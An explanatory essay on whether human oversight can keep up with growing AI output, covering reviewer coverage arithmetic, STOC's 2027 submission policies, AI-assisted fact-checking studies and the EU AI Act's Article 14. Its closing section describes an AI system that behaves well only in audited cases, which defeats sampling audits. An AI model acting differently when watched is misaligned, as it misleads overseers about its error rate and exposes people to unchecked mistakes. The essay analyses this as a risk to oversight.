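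This result follows partly from the model's definition of verification. A test that can automatically verify the work counts as ordinary production, so verification includes only the checks that still need human judgment. For the billing program, writing a good set of tests could remove much of the expensive verification that is the bottleneck in the model.

Another of the model's assumptions, that unverified AI work adds nothing to useful output and creates hidden risk, is too strong for many routine cases. Under the cost rule, the amount worth spending on a check falls as the AI becomes more reliable, so a case can become "unaffordable" to verify just because it is very unlikely to be wrong. If an AI errs once in 10,000 cases and an error costs $50, an unchecked case costs half a cent on average.

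## Can human checking keep up as AI does more and harder work?

A company can train a remote assistant for driverless cars in weeks or months, but training someone to judge a new mathematical proof or a change to security-critical code takes longer. In such fields, a shortage of qualified people may limit how much AI work people can check, even if companies are willing to pay for more checking.

### How quickly coverage can fall

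Oversight capacity is the amount of AI work that the available qualified people can check to a stated standard. Coverage compares it with the amount of work AI produces:

coverage = oversight capacity ÷ AI output

Suppose AI agents at a large company write 1,000 code changes a day, and the qualified reviewers have just enough time to read them all. Output then doubles every year, while the number of reviewers grows by 5% a year.

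| Year | Changes per day | Changes reviewers can read | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,050 | 53% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1,158 | 14% |
| 5 | 32,000 | 1,276 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 1,629 | 0.16% |

Faster hiring makes little difference. If the number of reviewers grew by 20% a year instead of 5%, coverage in year five would be 8% instead of 4%. With 5% growth, reviewers who kept reading everything would have to cut the time per change almost in half every year, from 30 minutes now to 72 seconds in year five. They could work that fast by skimming, but that would lower the standard of checking.

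The company could still measure how reliable the AI is. In year five, its reviewers could read 3,000 randomly chosen changes in less than three days. If they found no errors, the rule of three would put the error rate below about one in 1,000. But the reviewers would catch very few of the errors. If 1% of changes were wrong, about 307 faulty changes a day would go out unread. Reducing that to 10 a day would require an error rate of about 0.03%.

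### Few people can judge the hardest work

Learning to judge research mathematics typically takes a doctorate of about five years, followed by experience in the right specialty. If AI output doubles every year, it grows 32-fold in the five years a new student spends earning the degree.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from an internal model, by Aaronson's count (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026). One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that people seemed to understand almost none of the proofs yet.

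Software had already verified the Unique Games proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, so specialists didn't need to search for a faulty step. They still had to figure out why the proof works. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years and is married to Aaronson, found the paper so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help." She then studied it with an AI model and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. Aaronson reported that within about a month she was giving talks on it and probably understood it as well as anyone.

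If each of the 372 results took four specialists three weeks to understand, the total would be about 86 years of work for one person. Most of the results may be easier than this one. But adding more mathematicians would help only if they knew the right specialties.

Programming teams face the same limit on a smaller scale. In the earlier example, only two of ten programmers knew the payment code. Similarly, a change to encryption software needs a reviewer who understands both the program and how attackers break such programs, and hiring ten general programmers might not add anyone who can approve it. A company can therefore have enough people to read every routine change but far too few to review the dangerous ones, and a single coverage figure may not show this more serious shortage.

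### How a theory conference responded to 1,665 papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. STOC's public list for 2027 contains 1,665.

The program committee, which chooses the papers, has 99 members. If three people read each paper, each member would have to read about 50 papers when there are 1,665 submissions, compared with 24 when there are 800. STOC's published schedule leaves 13 weeks between the submission deadline and the decisions, so each member would have to read almost four papers a week. Outside reviewers do some of this work, but other conferences need reviewers too. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports 50% more submissions at SODA and 66% more at ITCS, two other theory conferences. At ICLR, a machine learning conference, submissions tripled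 to 60,000.

The committee worried that it could no longer have meaningful discussions about the papers. It also expected more mediocre papers from authors who didn't know the field's standards, and talks by people who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results. It attributed this to AI making it much easier to solve important problems without understanding them. A lower error rate would not remove these concerns, because reviewers still have to spend time on correct papers.

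The committee introduced these rules as experiments:

- Each author may appear on at most five submissions, to control the volume.
- Authors must give their names. The committee wants them to stand behind their work, and names make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest.
- All submissions are public. This should discourage unfinished drafts, and it lets reviewers use AI models without breaching confidentiality.
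- Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI and should disclose it, but reviewers should use it to support their judgment, not replace it.

The committee also promises to read only the first 12 pages of each paper and may reject a paper that is hard to follow. These rules reduce the time spent on each paper, and the cap on submissions reduces the number of papers.

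Watching every video once would take about 690 hours, or seven hours per committee member, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* make watching optional and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. A reviewer who sees within ten minutes that the author cannot explain the result may save a day of reading. Making the videos also takes authors time, which should discourage people from submitting papers they don't understand.

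The cap's effect is harder to judge because nobody knows how many papers it kept out. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new policies, and it received slightly more than 1,600 despite the cap. The cap also doesn't stop a large number of new authors from submitting one paper each.

Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) warned that the cap could hurt students whose advisers write many papers, and that judging papers by their videos could disadvantage non-native English speakers.

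A related proposal would reduce the reward for producing so many papers. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, cautiously recommended guidelines from a group of theory faculty. Under these guidelines, hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and test the candidate's understanding more thoroughly. Committees would read fewer papers but spend longer on each.

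### Making the work cheaper to check

Software can check the logic of a formal proof, so a person only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. If reading a long proof takes a specialist 80 hours and checking its formal statement takes 4, the specialist can cover 20 times as many results. The human check is still essential because a mistake in a definition can produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Automated tests can also reduce the amount of human checking needed for some programming work.

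A committee can't tell from a formal proof whether the result is important or what other researchers can learn from it. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians, recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice. It also acknowledges that many of its proposed changes, including new ways of evaluating research, might temporarily add to the burden on faculty. Some of the remedies could therefore take up the time of people who are already in short supply.

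The companies that produce the work can take on part of the burden of checking it. AGMAI, an independent group of mathematicians that advises on AI, surveyed the field and received over 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks AI companies to formalize proofs where possible, credit earlier work, have a model rewrite each proof in the usual style before release, and fund efforts to understand the results. OpenAI released Lean versions of many of its proofs, promised better citations and explanations, and said it would fund workshops and conferences. Clearer papers would have helped Moshkovitz, who complained of unclear steps and irrelevant citations.

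### Experiments with AI-assisted checkers

The most detailed recent test of AI assistance for human checkers involved fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) collected 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models and had skilled raters establish which were accurate. An AI with a search engine then judged the sentences, and so did 475 people recruited online, who had no special training in fact-checking.

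| Who judged the sentences | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Individual people, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the cases where it was least confident | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People improved the results even though the AI was more accurate overall. They judged only the 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, on which the AI was least confident. Their majority vote was right on 71.3% of those, compared with 60.5% for the AI. With the AI's evidence, people reduced the total number of errors from about 236 to 167.

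People relied on the AI too much when it showed them its verdict, explanation and confidence. Search results and quotations helped without causing overreliance. But as people gained practice, even this evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. A company would therefore have to keep testing whether its assistance still helps the people checking.

Checking the 280 sentences also took about 61 hours, at about 25 judgments an hour and an average of 5.5 judgments per sentence. Without assistance, people corrected a net of about 30 errors, or one every two hours. That much labor may be worthwhile for medical advice but not for ordinary chatbot answers.

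Other studies are less encouraging. The new display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* made people faster but no more accurate, and it made them more confident in the wrong answers they failed to spot. In the same series of studies, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. Only 12 people tested the display, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

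*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a much larger trial at AAAI-26, an AI conference, where an AI system finished all its reviews in less than 24 hours. In an optional survey with 5,834 responses, people preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The researchers also inserted errors into published papers, and the full system caught significantly more of these errors than the underlying model did alone. These results suggest that AI can do much of a reviewer's work, but a preference survey can't show how many serious errors both kinds of reviewer missed.

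AI can also check work before it reaches reviewers. STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors AI feedback before the 2026 deadline to help them find technical mistakes. Authors who fix mistakes early save reviewers time, though they may also submit papers they would otherwise have abandoned.

### Choosing what to check and how much to release

Low coverage does less harm if people check the riskiest work first. In the earlier example of an AI with four confidence levels, the least confident 4% of cases contained 85% of the errors. If code changes followed the same pattern, people at the company with 4% coverage in year five could still see most of the errors. By year ten, with coverage of 0.16%, they would see only about 6% of them. Checking the riskiest work first could therefore help the company for several years, but it could not keep up indefinitely with doubling output.

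The other option is to produce or release less. STOC's cap limits what its reviewers receive, but people can still write as many papers as they like and send rejected or withheld ones to another conference. A backlog can also grow quickly. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 21, 2026, said that the company's model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems and that the company was consulting outside mathematicians. About two weeks later, OpenAI released 372 results. The consultation improved how OpenAI presented the results, but it didn't limit their number to what mathematicians could absorb.

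AGMAI wanted companies to release significant results as soon as possible, but it also asked them to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. Stopping those tests would limit how many results companies produce, whereas delaying publication would leave finished results waiting inside the companies.

### Should AI output wait for people to check it?

Some researchers expect a shortage of human checking to limit the use of AI, as in Catalini and colleagues' model of verification costs. STOC's experience supports this for work that experts have to understand and compare. The argument is weaker where a test or formal proof can show whether the work is correct.

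Others expect AI to take over most of the checking. The fact-checking AI was already more accurate than the people, and Feige (2026) wrote in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that AI tools can improve both the speed and the quality of reviewing. People would still have to measure how well the AI checkers perform, especially if the checkers tend to miss the same errors as the AI that did the work. But the sample needed doesn't grow with the volume of work, so a fairly constant number of auditors could oversee a growing amount of it, as long as the AI doesn't keep changing or moving into new fields.

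A more cautious position is that companies should deploy AI only as fast as people can check it. This would prevent a company from exposing the public to errors because its use of AI had grown beyond what its staff could check. The harm from waiting depends on what people would do without the AI. If a conference paper waits a year, few people suffer. But if Waymo drove fewer miles and human drivers took over the rest, its published figures imply that those miles would have more than five times as many injury crashes.

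How much work people can check also depends on the standard they have to meet. If people had to approve every case, the company in the coding example could release only 1,276 changes a day in year five. If they only had to audit enough cases each month to show 99.9% reliability, the company could release all 32,000, and they would have most of their time left for risky changes. Auditing seems more practical for routine work, while approving every case makes sense when a single error could do irreversible damage.

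### What Article 14 requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The system must enable overseers to:

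- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- interrupt it safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

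Article 14 of the EU AI Act specifies how many people must check a system's output in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely by biometric features such as their faces, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

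For everything else, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article sets no staffing ratio, minimum coverage or detection rate. One person working six hours a day and spending three minutes per case could check 120 of a million daily decisions, or 0.012%. A regulator could argue that this isn't effective oversight.

Much therefore depends on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a bank has trained an overseer and given them a stop button, but only an experiment could show whether the overseer catches 80% of wrong credit decisions or 20%.

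As of December 2026, the requirement doesn't yet apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives December 2, 2027, as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is August 2, 2028. The EU postponed the rules partly because standards organizations missed their deadlines for the technical standards companies need. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management.

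### When errors are not accidents

The staffing arithmetic treats errors as accidents that are just as likely whether or not anyone is checking. An audit depends on this assumption, because it uses the checked cases to estimate the error rate in the unchecked ones. The overall error rate is:

overall error rate = share checked × error rate when checked + share unchecked × error rate when unchecked

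If an AI system makes errors at the same rate whether or not people are checking it, a random sample of its work gives a fair estimate of that rate. If the system behaves differently when people check it, the sample measures only its error rate while being checked.

Suppose a company audits 3,000 of a million daily cases and finds no errors. By the rule of three, it concludes that the error rate is below 0.1%. But if the system makes no errors in the checked cases and gets 1% of the others wrong, it still makes almost 10,000 errors a day. If the company audited 30,000 cases instead, it would still find no errors and would conclude that the rate is below 0.01%, when the true rate is almost 100 times that.

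The same bias would arise without any intent on the system's part if a company ran its audits on a quiet server and the system made more mistakes under heavy use. In either case, hiring more auditors or more careful ones wouldn't correct the estimate, because the errors are not in the cases they see. The load formula would still give the number of people the audits keep busy, but the company could no longer use the audit results to decide how many checkers it needs.
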